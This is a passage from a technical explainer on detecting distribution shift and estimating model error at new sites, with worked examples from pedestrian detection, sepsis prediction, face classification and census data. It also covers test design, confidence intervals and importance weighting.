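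The most successful method overall compared the confidences that the image classifier itself produced, using a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for each class and a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 test images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The domain classifier detected 21%, 51% and 67%. Shifts that affected few images were harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the best method detected 84% of shifts that altered every image but only 54% of those that altered a tenth of them. A condition missing from the training data is likewise harder to detect when it makes up a small part of the deployment data.

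Later work has narrowed that recommendation. Roschewitz and colleagues tested shifts in X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and found that comparing a model's outputs works well for detecting changes in how common a disease is but badly for many other changes. With 250 mammography examinations, comparing outputs detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. Comparing outputs did better when the frequency of disease changed, and the feature tests detected fewer than half of those changes. The researchers therefore recommend running both kinds of test. With 1,000 images, the combination detected nearly every type of shift they tried more than 80% of the time.

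The choice of network also mattered. Networks trained with labels did not detect a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% in one set of chest X-rays, even with large test sets. Networks trained without labels detected changes of this kind 85% of the time with 250 images and every time with 1,000. Training a network to recognise pneumonia does little to make it preserve other details of the image, and networks trained without labels keep more of them. An ordinary network trained without labels on everyday photographs was good enough for medical images.

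Roschewitz and colleagues leave out domain classifiers because each comparison requires training a new one. That is a serious burden for a hospital that tests continuously, but a team making a single comparison before release has to train only one classifier, which also gives it a ranked list of suspicious cases to look at.

### Testing coverage by distance

Both two-sample tests respond to differences in frequency as well as to absent cases. To look specifically for cases that the sample lacks, analysts can measure how far each deployment case lies from its nearest training case. If φ(x) stands for the features of x, the distance for a deployment case y is

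d(y) = min_i ‖φ(y) − φ(x_i)‖,

where the minimum runs over the training cases.

To judge which distances are large, the detector's developers could set aside some training trips, measure the distance from each of their frames to the nearest frame in the remaining trips, and use as a threshold the distance that only 1% of the set-aside frames exceed. If 7% of deployment frames exceed this threshold, roughly 6% of deployment probably lies outside the area that the sample covers. The developers have to set aside whole trips because neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so setting aside individual frames would make the threshold so small that nearly all of deployment would seem uncovered.

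The result depends on the features. Suppose they are brightness and road wetness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample contains dry nights at (0.1, 0) and rainy days at (0.8, 1). A rainy night at (0.1, 1) is 0.7 away from the nearest training case, so it stands out. If the features omit wetness, its distance from a dry night is 0 and the sample appears to cover it. Rescaling one feature can change which training case is nearest. Two-sample tests, too, can give different results for different representations of the same data, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026).

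A small distance to the nearest training case is also weak evidence that the model has learned a condition. A single training frame of a snowy night is enough to make the distance small for other snowy nights, but a detector can learn little from one frame. The distance to the tenth-nearest training case is small only if the sample contains at least ten similar examples, which should preferably come from different trips.

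### Reading p-values

Xu used a generative model to turn daytime driving images into synthetic night images, then ran MMD tests on PCA features to see whether adding these images brought the training data closer to real night images. Each test used 1,000 images from each set. The average p-value over 30 repetitions was 0.03 for the original training data and 0.15 for the augmented data. Xu took the increase as proof that the augmented data were significantly more similar to the night images.

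A p-value is the probability of getting a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed if the two populations were identical. A value above 0.05 means only that the test did not find clear evidence of a difference. With the same features and sample size, a rise in the p-value suggests that the discrepancy became smaller. The MMD itself would measure this more directly, but Xu gives only p-values.

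The average p-value of 0.15 is evidence that a difference remained. If two populations match, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average over many repetitions should be near 0.5. Xu's repetitions were not fully independent because they reused some images, but 0.15 is still far below 0.5. Xu also defines the augmented set as real and synthetic night images, with no day images, so part of the improvement probably came from replacing day images with real night ones rather than from adding synthetic ones. The detector's better night scores are stronger evidence that the synthetic images helped.

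A test's result also depends on how many cases it uses. Suppose the developers have improved their collection to 27% night frames, while deployment still has 30%. If random samples from each happened to show exactly these shares, a standard test of two proportions would give:

| Frames from each side | p-value | 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | −9.5 to 15.5 |
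| 1,000 | 0.14 | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.000003 | 1.7 to 4.3 |

The difference is 3 percentage points in every row, and with miss rates of 2% and 20% it would change the overall miss rate by only about half a point. A team could get a reassuring p-value by testing fewer frames. With ten frames each from the training sample and the deployment data, even the original difference between 5% and 30% night frames would reach significance only about 9% of the time in Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. By contrast, du Pisanie and colleagues calculate that in a sample of 100,000, a change from 50% to 50.5% male customers gives a p-value of 0.15%, though few bankers would care about such a small change.

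*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) addresses both problems by reversing the hypotheses. An equivalence test assumes that the distributions differ by at least a margin θ, whereas an ordinary test assumes that they are equal. The team can conclude that the distributions match well enough only if there is strong evidence that the difference is smaller than θ. A sample too small to provide that evidence leaves the team without a conclusion instead of reassuring it.

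The table's intervals allow a simple version of this. If the developers can accept an error of 5 points in the night share, 10,000 frames are enough to show that the collection is within that margin, because the whole interval lies below 5. The ordinary test rejects equality in the same row, and both results are right because the shares differ, but by less than 5 points. With 1,000 frames, the interval extends to 7 points, so the team has shown neither a difference nor an adequate match.

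Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, also test against a tolerance, but they start by assuming that the difference is within it. They suggest reading a non-significant result as "within tolerance". With few cases, that reading has the same problem as Xu's, because the test may have missed a larger difference. Their method is better suited to detecting differences that exceed the tolerance than to confirming that two datasets are close enough.

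Choosing a margin for the MMD is hard because its units have no fixed relation to a model's error. Zhou and colleagues propose using the MMD between a known pair of datasets as the margin. The detector's developers could use the MMD between data from two cities where they have measured the same miss rate, although another shift of that size might still harm the detector's performance more.

### What a comparison of inputs leaves open

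Detecting concept shift requires labels from deployment, because comparing inputs alone cannot reveal it. In the earlier example, scooter riders come to count as pedestrians but the distribution of images stays the same, so the MMD between old and new images is zero and no domain classifier can separate them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists this among the open problems of such tests, which assume that the relation between label and input has not changed.

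An input can also change when the outcome it is meant to predict does not. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender then makes an enquiry about everyone for its advertising. All customers now appear riskier, and a stability index would register a change in the population, although no customer has become less likely to repay.

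A table leaves out conditions that nobody recorded, and features may not capture them either. If pedestrians in wheelchairs are rare and small in the image, their absence from the training sample may hardly affect an average over 1,000 frames. The developers would have to search for them specifically, for instance in deployment footage.

Even a real, clearly detected difference may do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. Their methods detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found that the official training and test images of MNIST differ. The handwritten sixes in the two sets have slightly different shapes (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this difference was also harmless.

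*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested a detector of input shifts on a model that estimates the state of radio channels, and found that the detector both raised needless alarms and missed failures. The researchers set it to raise a false alarm 5% of the time under familiar conditions. It raised an alarm in 43% of the periods in one harmless condition, but in only 13% of the periods in a condition where the model's estimates had become much worse.

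To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to deployment and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the cases. Because these are the most unusual deployment cases, checking them can reveal a failure at night, but the developers would need a different sample to estimate the overall miss rate.

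## Measuring error in each condition and at new sites

To find out how many pedestrians the detector misses in each condition, its developers need labelled cases from that condition. They have to collect those cases separately, without repeating the selection that shaped the training sample.

### Building a separate test set

The pedestrian detector's developers could ask a random sample of customers for recordings, or send out cars on a schedule that covers the night. They should label the recordings without applying the filter that deleted dark frames from the training data. The test set doesn't need to contain each condition in the same proportion as in deployment, because the developers can later weight each condition's miss rate by its proportion in deployment.

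Testers also have to hold out whole trips for the test set. If they shuffled the frames of a video and set aside 20% for testing, about 96% of the test frames would come immediately before or after a training frame in the original video. A detector that had memorised the pedestrians in the training frames would then score as well as one that can recognise people in general.

Sometimes developers have to hold out larger units, such as whole clinics. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a dataset of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic's pictures often included a ruler to track tumour growth. If both clinics supply both training and test images, a model can score well by detecting the ruler. Testing the model at a third clinic with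 different practices would expose the problem.

Which unit to hold out for testing depends on what the developers want to claim. Held-out trips give evidence about new trips by the same fleet, held-out cities about new cities, and a held-out final year about later use. A million frames from one held-out city still count as only one observation of how much cities differ.

### How many cases each condition needs

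Suppose the test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 950 by day and 50 at night, and the detector misses 10 of the 50. The estimated miss rate at night is 20%. A common 95% confidence interval for a proportion is the Wilson interval. With p̂ for the observed rate, n for the number of independent cases and z = 1.96, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 10 misses among 50, this runs from about 11% to 33%. If the detector misses 2% by day and customers do 30% of their driving at night, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 4.8% to 11.3%. Changing the mix of the same 1,000 test cases makes the estimate much more precise:

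| Day cases | Night cases | 95% interval at night, if 20% are missed | Standard error of the overall deployment miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 11% to 33% | 1.7 points |
| 700 | 300 | 16% to 25% | 0.8 points |
| 500 | 500 | 17% to 24% | 0.7 points |

The equal split gives a slightly more precise estimate than the split that matches deployment, even for the overall miss rate, because results vary more at night. The overall estimate is most precise when the number of cases in each condition is proportional to w√(p(1 − p)), where w is the condition's share of deployment and p is its miss rate. Here that means about 45% day cases and 55% night cases.

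A model can pass every test case and still have a failure rate above zero. The probability that a model with failure rate p passes n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, so if a model passes 300 cases with no failures, its failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 0.1%, developers would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

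Requiring zero failures also rejects many adequate models. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of handling 300 cases without a failure. A team that needs to show that the failure rate is below 1% should plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

### Why consecutive frames count for less

These calculations assume independent cases. If 300 night frames come from ten clips of 30 frames, each showing one pedestrian, a detector that finds the person in the first frame of a clip will probably find them in the other 29. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.9, the divisor is 27.1, so the 300 frames give about as much information as 11 independent ones. If the detector misses none of 11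 independent cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is still about 24%.

Analysts can also resample whole clusters. They draw trips at random with replacement, recalculate the miss rate, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times to see how much the rate varies. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) used this method to account for repeat visits by the same patient in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which tested a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Resampling can't add failures that the test set lacks, so if the detector missed nobody, every resample also has a miss rate of zero and the interval has no width.

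### The danger of searching many small groups

A team that breaks its results down by enough conditions will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose it divides 5,000 test pedestrians into 100 groups of 50, and the detector's true miss rate is 5% in every group. On average, about four groups will have six or more misses, an apparent rate of at least 12%, and about eight groups will have no misses.

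To limit false alarms, the team can list the most important conditions before the test and collect enough cases for each. If an unlisted group looks bad, the team can test a few hundred new cases from that group. This works better than requiring stronger evidence before flagging any group. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 100 groups below about 5%, the team would have to ignore every group with fewer than 10 misses, and it would then usually overlook a group whose true miss rate was 12%.

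In Dutta and colleagues' results, only one patient among 1,397 obstetric admissions had sepsis under one definition. Only about 4% of the other patients had a lower risk score than this patient, so the model appears to have ranked the group almost exactly backwards. The 95% interval is narrow, from 3% to 5%, but every resample that contains a sepsis case contains this same patient, so the interval doesn't reflect how the model would score another patient with sepsis.

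### Gender classification of faces

External validation means testing a model on data from a place, period or source not used to build it. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. They built a test set balanced by gender and skin type because two existing collections of faces were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

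The older collections could have hidden such a failure. A hypothetical system might be wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everyone else. If half the people of each skin type are women, its overall error would be 3.1% on a collection that is 86.2% lighter-skinned and 9.3% on one balanced by skin type.

The results show that the errors were unequal, but not why. The companies may have trained their systems on too few darker-skinned women. Poorly exposed photographs or less accurate training labels could also have contributed. To separate these causes, someone would have to retrain the same system, changing only the mix of faces in its training data, as Xu did with night images.

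### Sepsis prediction in hospitals

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published one of several external validations in which the model performed poorly. These studies used the AUROC, or AUC, which here is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results in outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other prediction tools also tended to score lower in outside studies than in the company's own.

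A biased training sample was only one possible cause. The model used antibiotic prescriptions as an input, and doctors might prescribe antibiotics only after they suspect an infection. The model's developers and outside researchers also defined sepsis differently.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems after each began using the new version. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same data. All four systems had first adjusted the new version to their own patients, but it was also a different type of model with revised methods, so the improvement can't be credited to local data alone.

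The four systems' results differed considerably:

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to detect 60% of cases | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Sepsis cases excluded from the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 38.9% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 44.2% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 71.5% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 60.3% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's alarm threshold of 37, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest two explanations, both concerning the mix of patients: the model is better at recognising infections that patients arrive with than those that develop in hospital, and patients at specialist centres are harder to assess.

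The results in the last column depend on which patients were included in the test. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting them as missed would reduce the share detected from 60% to 42% in Michigan and to 54% at Emory. More patients are excluded at hospitals that process blood tests more slowly, so the four scores come from differently selected groups.

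Dutta and colleagues' study isolates another cause, the definition of the label. They trained the second version on about 250,000 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in early 2023, then ran it on 198,494 later encounters there without showing doctors the scores. The AUROC was 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one used in training and 0.94 under one based on hospital quality reporting. The model and the patients were the same, so only the definition can explain the 0.09 difference. That is almost as large as the difference between Michigan and MetroHealth, two sites that used the same definition.

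The same study also shows how much AUROC depends on the mix of patients. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and most of them were easy to recognise as free of sepsis. Under the training definition, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that wants to use the model for admitted patients like these should base its plans on the lower figure.

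### Maternal risk and kidney failure

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* study of a model that identifies high-risk pregnancies from measurements such as blood pressure and glucose. The model had an AUROC of 0.964 in its internal test on Asian benchmark data and 0.865 on 382 records from three Nigerian hospitals. At a threshold that classified 80% of low-risk women as low-risk, it detected 95.7% of high-risk women in the internal test but 74.5% in Nigeria. Its calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.234.

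Among the third of Nigerian women with the highest glucose, the AUROC was 0.581 (95% interval 0.430 to 0.732). This group has only about 127 women, and they all have high glucose, which is one of the model's inputs, so they are harder to rank even without any shift. A fair comparison would require the AUROC for the corresponding third of the internal test set.

The fall in Nigeria could come from a different mix of women, different equipment or different rules for calling a pregnancy high-risk. Comparing training sources gives stronger evidence that the training data mattered. Models trained on one public collection reached an AUROC of 0.920 on the Nigerian records, while those trained on another reached 0.816 on the same records and labels. That difference must come from the training data, but the two collections may differ in labelling and quality as well as in which women they include.

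Performance can also hold up well at a distant site. *Development and validation of the SARIR score* (2026) describes a model that predicts death within 28 days of starting dialysis or similar treatment for kidney injury caused by sepsis. Its developers trained it on 1,112 patients from an American database. It had an AUROC of 0.839 on 477 other patients from that database and 0.817 on 213 patients in Wuxi, China. The standard error for the Wuxi group is about 0.03 even if half of them died, so the results are compatible with no loss or with a loss several points larger than the one observed.

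A model may also score lower at a new site because the cases there are harder for any model to predict. In a simulation, *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) used the true probabilities at the new site as predictions, so no model with the same inputs could do better. The scores still changed with the mix of cases. A hospital with enough labelled records can train a local model and measure how much better it does than the imported model.

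### Separating a shift in inputs from a changed relation

Once a team has labels from both places, it can ask how much of a performance drop comes from a different mix of inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and labels. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method for this. Let R_train(x) be the model's average error on cases with input x under the training relation, and R_deploy(x) the same under the deployment relation. The two can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places, so Cai and colleagues define a shared mix of inputs,

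s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the input frequencies in training and deployment. This mix favours inputs that are common in both. The change in error is then the sum of three differences:

- E_shared[R_train] − E_train[R_train], the effect of moving from the training mix to the shared mix
- E_shared[R_deploy] − E_shared[R_train], the effect of the changed relation
- E_deploy[R_deploy] − E_shared[R_deploy], the effect of moving from the shared mix to the deployment mix

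Suppose the pedestrian detector's customers do 30% of their driving at night, and the carmaker has also started to count scooter riders as pedestrians, which raises the miss rates to 3% by day and 24% at night. The four averages are:

| Day and night shares | Miss rates by day and at night | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 95% and 5% | Old: 2% and 20% | 2.9% |
| Shared: 90.4% and 9.6% | Old: 2% and 20% | 3.7% |
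| Shared: 90.4% and 9.6% | New: 3% and 24% | 5.0% |
| Deployment: 70% and 30% | New: 3% and 24% | 9.3% |

The new definition accounts for 1.3 points of the 6.4-point increase, and the mix of day and night accounts for 5.1 (0.8 + 4.3). This division isn't unique. The final step uses the new miss rates, so it attributes to the mix some misses that would not have occurred under the old definition.

With many inputs, a team can't list every combination of values, so Cai and colleagues use a domain classifier, which estimates whether a case came from training or deployment. Given equal numbers of cases from both, they weight each training case by the classifier's probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment case by the probability that it came from training. In the example, a night frame from training gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.35 = 0.86, and a day frame gets 0.70 / 1.65 = 0.42.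 The method needs labeled cases from deployment, but far fewer than training a new model would.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census records, using models that predict whether a person has a job. They knew what they had changed in each case, so they could check the results:

| Training data → test data | Training mix to shared mix | Changed relation | Shared mix to deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|
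| West Virginia, education omitted → Maryland | 0.78 points | 6.29 points | 1.35 points |
| People aged 25 or under → all ages | 0.23 points | −0.01 points | 17.21 points |
| Too many people aged 25 or under → all ages | 2.03 points | 0.27 points | 5.15 points |

In the first case, people in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, which affects employment. Because the data left out education, people with identical inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

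The near-zero figure for a changed relation in the second case applies only to people aged 25 or under, because the training data contain nobody older. If the relation is different among older people, that difference counts towards the last column. The decomposition therefore can't separate the two causes in a condition that is absent from the training sample.

The result also depends on which features the analyst compares. Cai and colleagues examined two networks that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 or later. When they compared the internal features of the first, an ordinary network, the mix accounted for 7.4 points, nearly all of the loss. The second network had been trained to make its features look alike in both periods. Its loss from the mix was only 1.7 points, but the relation between its features and the labels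 changed between periods, which added 5.3 points and left the total loss almost the same.

The method works only for errors that are averages over single cases, such as a miss rate. The AUROC compares pairs of patients, so decomposing the sepsis results this way would require a different measure. Formal tests such as those in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) can separately detect changes in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them, but they don't measure how those changes affect a model's error.

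### Changed relations in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to five tables of census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods where a model's accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points from the first to the second. In 87% of the pairs, a changed relation between the inputs and the outcome accounted for over half of the loss, though they give the figure as 80% in their introduction. Because they selected pairs with large losses, this doesn't mean that most shifts in tabular data are of this kind.

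They attribute this to missing information. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so the same image gets the same label anywhere. A row of a table often lacks a factor that affects the outcome. If that factor differs between places, the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome differs too. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) draws the same contrast between images and tables.

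A model trained on data from California predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and a change in how the inputs relate to income accounted for 89% of the drop. When Liu and colleagues added how well each person speaks English as an input, accuracy rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico but only to 81.8% in California. A developer with only Californian data would have had little reason to add that input, and collecting more Californian records with the original inputs would not have supplied it.

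A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes also makes it harder to choose a model. Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods, each with many settings. When they shifted the age mix within California, a model's accuracy on the original mix explained 84% of the variation in its accuracy on the new mix. When models were moved between California and Puerto Rico, it explained only 19%. A team that moves a tabular model to a new region therefore needs some labelled cases from that region even to choose among its models.

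## Estimating deployment error without deployment labels

A team may have no labelled cases from deployment before release. Suppose the pedestrian detector's developers have footage from customers' cars, but nobody has marked the pedestrians in it. They can still estimate the detector's miss rate in deployment by counting the frames that show night streets and combining that count with the miss rates from their own labelled test set. The estimate depends on assumptions, some of which the developers can't check from the footage.

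### Importance weights

The importance weight of a case with input x is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the sample:

w(x) = P_deploy(x) / P_train(x).

Night frames make up 30% of deployment and 5% of the sample, so each has a weight of 0.30 / 0.05 = 6. Each day frame has a weight of 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74.

Let L be the loss on one case, here 1 if the detector misses the pedestrian and 0 if it finds them. The weighted average loss in the sample is

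E_train[w(x) · L] = Σ_x P_train(x) · (P_deploy(x) / P_train(x)) · E[L | x] = Σ_x P_deploy(x) · E[L | x] = E_deploy[L].

P_train(x) cancels only if it is above zero for every input that occurs in deployment, which is the coverage condition. The last step also requires covariate shift, under which a given input has the same average loss in training and deployment.

In a test set of 2,000 frames with one pedestrian each, the detector would miss 38 of 1,900 people by day and 20 of 100 at night. Counting the 58 misses equally gives the reported rate of 2.9%. Weighting each daytime miss by 0.74 and each nighttime miss by 6 gives (38 × 0.74 + 20 × 6) / 2,000, or 7.4%.

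Weighting by light alone assumes that the night frames in the test set are typical of night driving, which they aren't if a filter has deleted the darkest ones. The developers can check for this by comparing the brightness of their night frames with that of night frames from customers' cars.

When there are many inputs, a domain classifier can supply the weights. If the developers train it on equal numbers of sample and deployment cases, a case's weight is the odds that it came from deployment. For a night frame, those odds are 0.857 to 0.143, or 6 to 1. But if the classifier recognises a harmless difference in file format between the sample and deployment, it would give nearly every sample frame a weight close to zero. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an alternative that calculates weights using only groups of cases that matter to the model's loss.

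### Effective sample size

Weighting makes an estimate less precise because a few cases can dominate it. If the losses are independent and all have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² · Σw² / (Σw)². An unweighted average of m cases has variance σ² / m. The two are equal when

m = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the effective sample size. For the detector's 10,000 frames, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to 500 × 36 + 9,500 × 0.543, or about 23,160. The effective sample size is therefore about 4,300. Dividing the original size by the effective size gives the design effect, here 2.3.

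The effective size falls quickly as night frames become rarer:

| Night frames among 10,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 4,318 |
| 50 | 60 | 541 |
| 5 | 600 | 55 |
| 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

With five night frames, one more miss at night would raise the estimated overall miss rate by 6 percentage points.

Even an effective sample size of 4,300 is optimistic for this detector, because its results vary more at night, where the weights are large. With the actual variances, the standard error of the estimate is 0.55 percentage points, about what 2,300 random deployment frames would give. The effective sample size is a quick check for uneven weights, but the developers should calculate the error margin from the weighted losses.

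### When the sample has no night frames

If the developers delete all the night frames, the weight for night becomes 0.30 / 0, which is undefined. Each day frame has a weight of 0.70, so daytime misses make up 0.70 × 2% = 1.4% of all pedestrians. The miss rate at night could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anything from 1.4% to 31.4%.

Software can hide this, because many programs rescale the weights to average 1. Every remaining frame would then have a weight of 1, the estimated miss rate would be 2%, and the effective sample size would be all 9,500 remaining frames. The developers should check the average weight before rescaling. It should be close to 1, and an average of 0.70 means that 30% of deployment has no counterpart in the sample.

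### What unlabelled cases can't settle

The calculation for the detector assumes covariate shift. Under a different kind of shift, the same data can imply a very different error. In the earlier X-ray example, a sign appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and half of the patients in the hospital sample are ill. Suppose a simple model classifies a patient as ill whenever the sign is present, and 14% of the unlabelled X-rays from a screening programme show the sign.

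| Assumption | Share of screened people who are ill | Ill people missed per 1,000 screened | False alarms per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the sign means the same as in the hospital | 21.2% | 86 | 14 |
| Label shift: the disease looks the same as in the hospital | 5% | 5 | 95 |

Both rows fit the hospital's labelled data and the programme's unlabelled X-rays exactly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that any method whose estimates are right under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift, and vice versa, unless the two errors happen to be equal. More X-rays would make the 14% figure more precise, but as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, they can't show which way of assigning labels produced it.

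The team therefore has to choose between the rows using what it knows about how the data were selected. If the hospital deliberately collected equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the selection depended on the label, which supports the second row. A few labelled cases from the programme would also help, since 21% and 5% are far apart.

Some methods use the model's own confidence instead of weights. They learn from labelled cases how confidence relates to accuracy, then use that relation to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence on deployment inputs. This relation can also change under distribution shift, as the calibration results for image classifiers showed. In addition, a detector may output no confidence score for a pedestrian it missed.

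A technical fault can also look like a change in the population. If a faulty camera darkened a tenth of the daytime frames, an automatic count would mistake them for night images and put the night share at 37% instead of 30%, and weighting would raise the estimated miss rate to 8.7%. That estimate would not reflect how well the detector handles darkened daytime images. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* examines such combinations of faults and population changes, which earlier methods for estimating performance mostly leave out.

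### Covariate shift combined with selective labels

Sometimes the labelled data have selective labels. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate a model's error in a new hospital (the target) when the original hospital (the source) has outcomes only for patients whom doctors chose to test. The target supplies patients' details but no outcomes.

Let D be 1 if a source patient was tested and 0 otherwise, and let π(x) be the probability of a test for a source patient with details x. The identification formula, which expresses the unknown error through quantities that can be observed, is

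target loss = E_target[μ(x)] = E_source[ (P_target(x) / P_source(x)) · (D / π(x)) · L ],

where μ(x) is the average loss among tested source patients with details x. The formula has two weights. One is the importance weight, which corrects for the different mix of patients. The other, 1/π(x), makes each tested patient also stand for similar patients whom nobody tested.

In an invented example, a source hospital has 1,000 patients, 800 younger and 200 older. Doctors test half of the younger patients and a tenth of the older ones. The model makes errors on 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. The target hospital has equal numbers of younger and older patients.

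| Group | Tested | Model's errors among them | Importance weight | 1/π | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 400 | 40 | 0.625 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Older | 20 | 6 | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |

Without weights, the error rate is 46 / 420, or 11%. Correcting only for who was tested gives 14%, and correcting only for the mix of patients gives 13.3%. Correcting for both gives (40 × 1.25 + 6 × 25) / 1,000 = 20%, the true rate in the target hospital. However, the weights make the estimate less precise, because they reduce the effective sample size from 420 tested patients to only 76.

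To reduce this problem, Ulichney and Coston combine both sides of the formula. They train a helper model to predict the loss μ(x), average its predictions over the target patients, and add a correction. The correction is the weighted average of actual loss minus predicted loss among tested source patients. If the helper model predicted a 10% error for older patients when the true error was 20%, the 20 older patients' results would add the missing 10 points. If the weights were wrong but the helper model was right, the differences would average zero and the estimate would still be right.

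In practice, both helper models are somewhat wrong. The remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so when both errors are small, the bias is much smaller. The method also fits the helper models on one group of patients and calculates the estimate on another, so that memorised cases don't distort the result. Combining the correction with a split sample is called double machine learning.

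The formula relies on four assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning for the two hospitals | Can the data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on recorded inputs | Among source patients with the same details, who gets tested is unrelated to the outcome | No |
| Covariate shift | Patients with the same details have the same risk in both hospitals | Not without outcomes from the target |
| Positivity | Every kind of source patient has some chance of a test | Partly, by looking for groups that doctors rarely or never test |
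| Bounded importance weights | No kind of target patient is absent or extremely rare in the source | Partly, by comparing the two hospitals' patients |

A team can't check every assumption from the data, so it also has to ask how doctors decide whom to test and whether the two hospitals define and treat the condition the same way.

### Results on the eICU database

Ulichney and Coston tried their estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to US intensive care units. They trained a model at a hospital with a typical mix of patients and estimated its error at three others. One had younger patients and more African American patients, one had more white patients, and one had older patients.

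The researchers first used patients' real details but simulated the outcomes and the decisions to test, so they could calculate the true error. Older patients had a higher risk. The researchers made testing depend increasingly on patients' details, so that older patients' outcomes were observed less often, while keeping the share of tested patients at about 30%. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the mix of patients overestimated the error, and more so as testing became more selective. Correcting only for testing was approximately unbiased when the target resembled the source, but not at the other hospitals. Multiplying the two weights without the added correction also gave biased estimates.

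The advantage of making both corrections was smaller for total error, which includes random variation as well as bias. Correcting only for the patient mix did about as well at the hospital with younger patients, and correcting only for testing did about as well at the hospital with more white patients. At the hospital with older patients, the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods. A team has reason to make both corrections because it can't know in advance which one would be enough alone.

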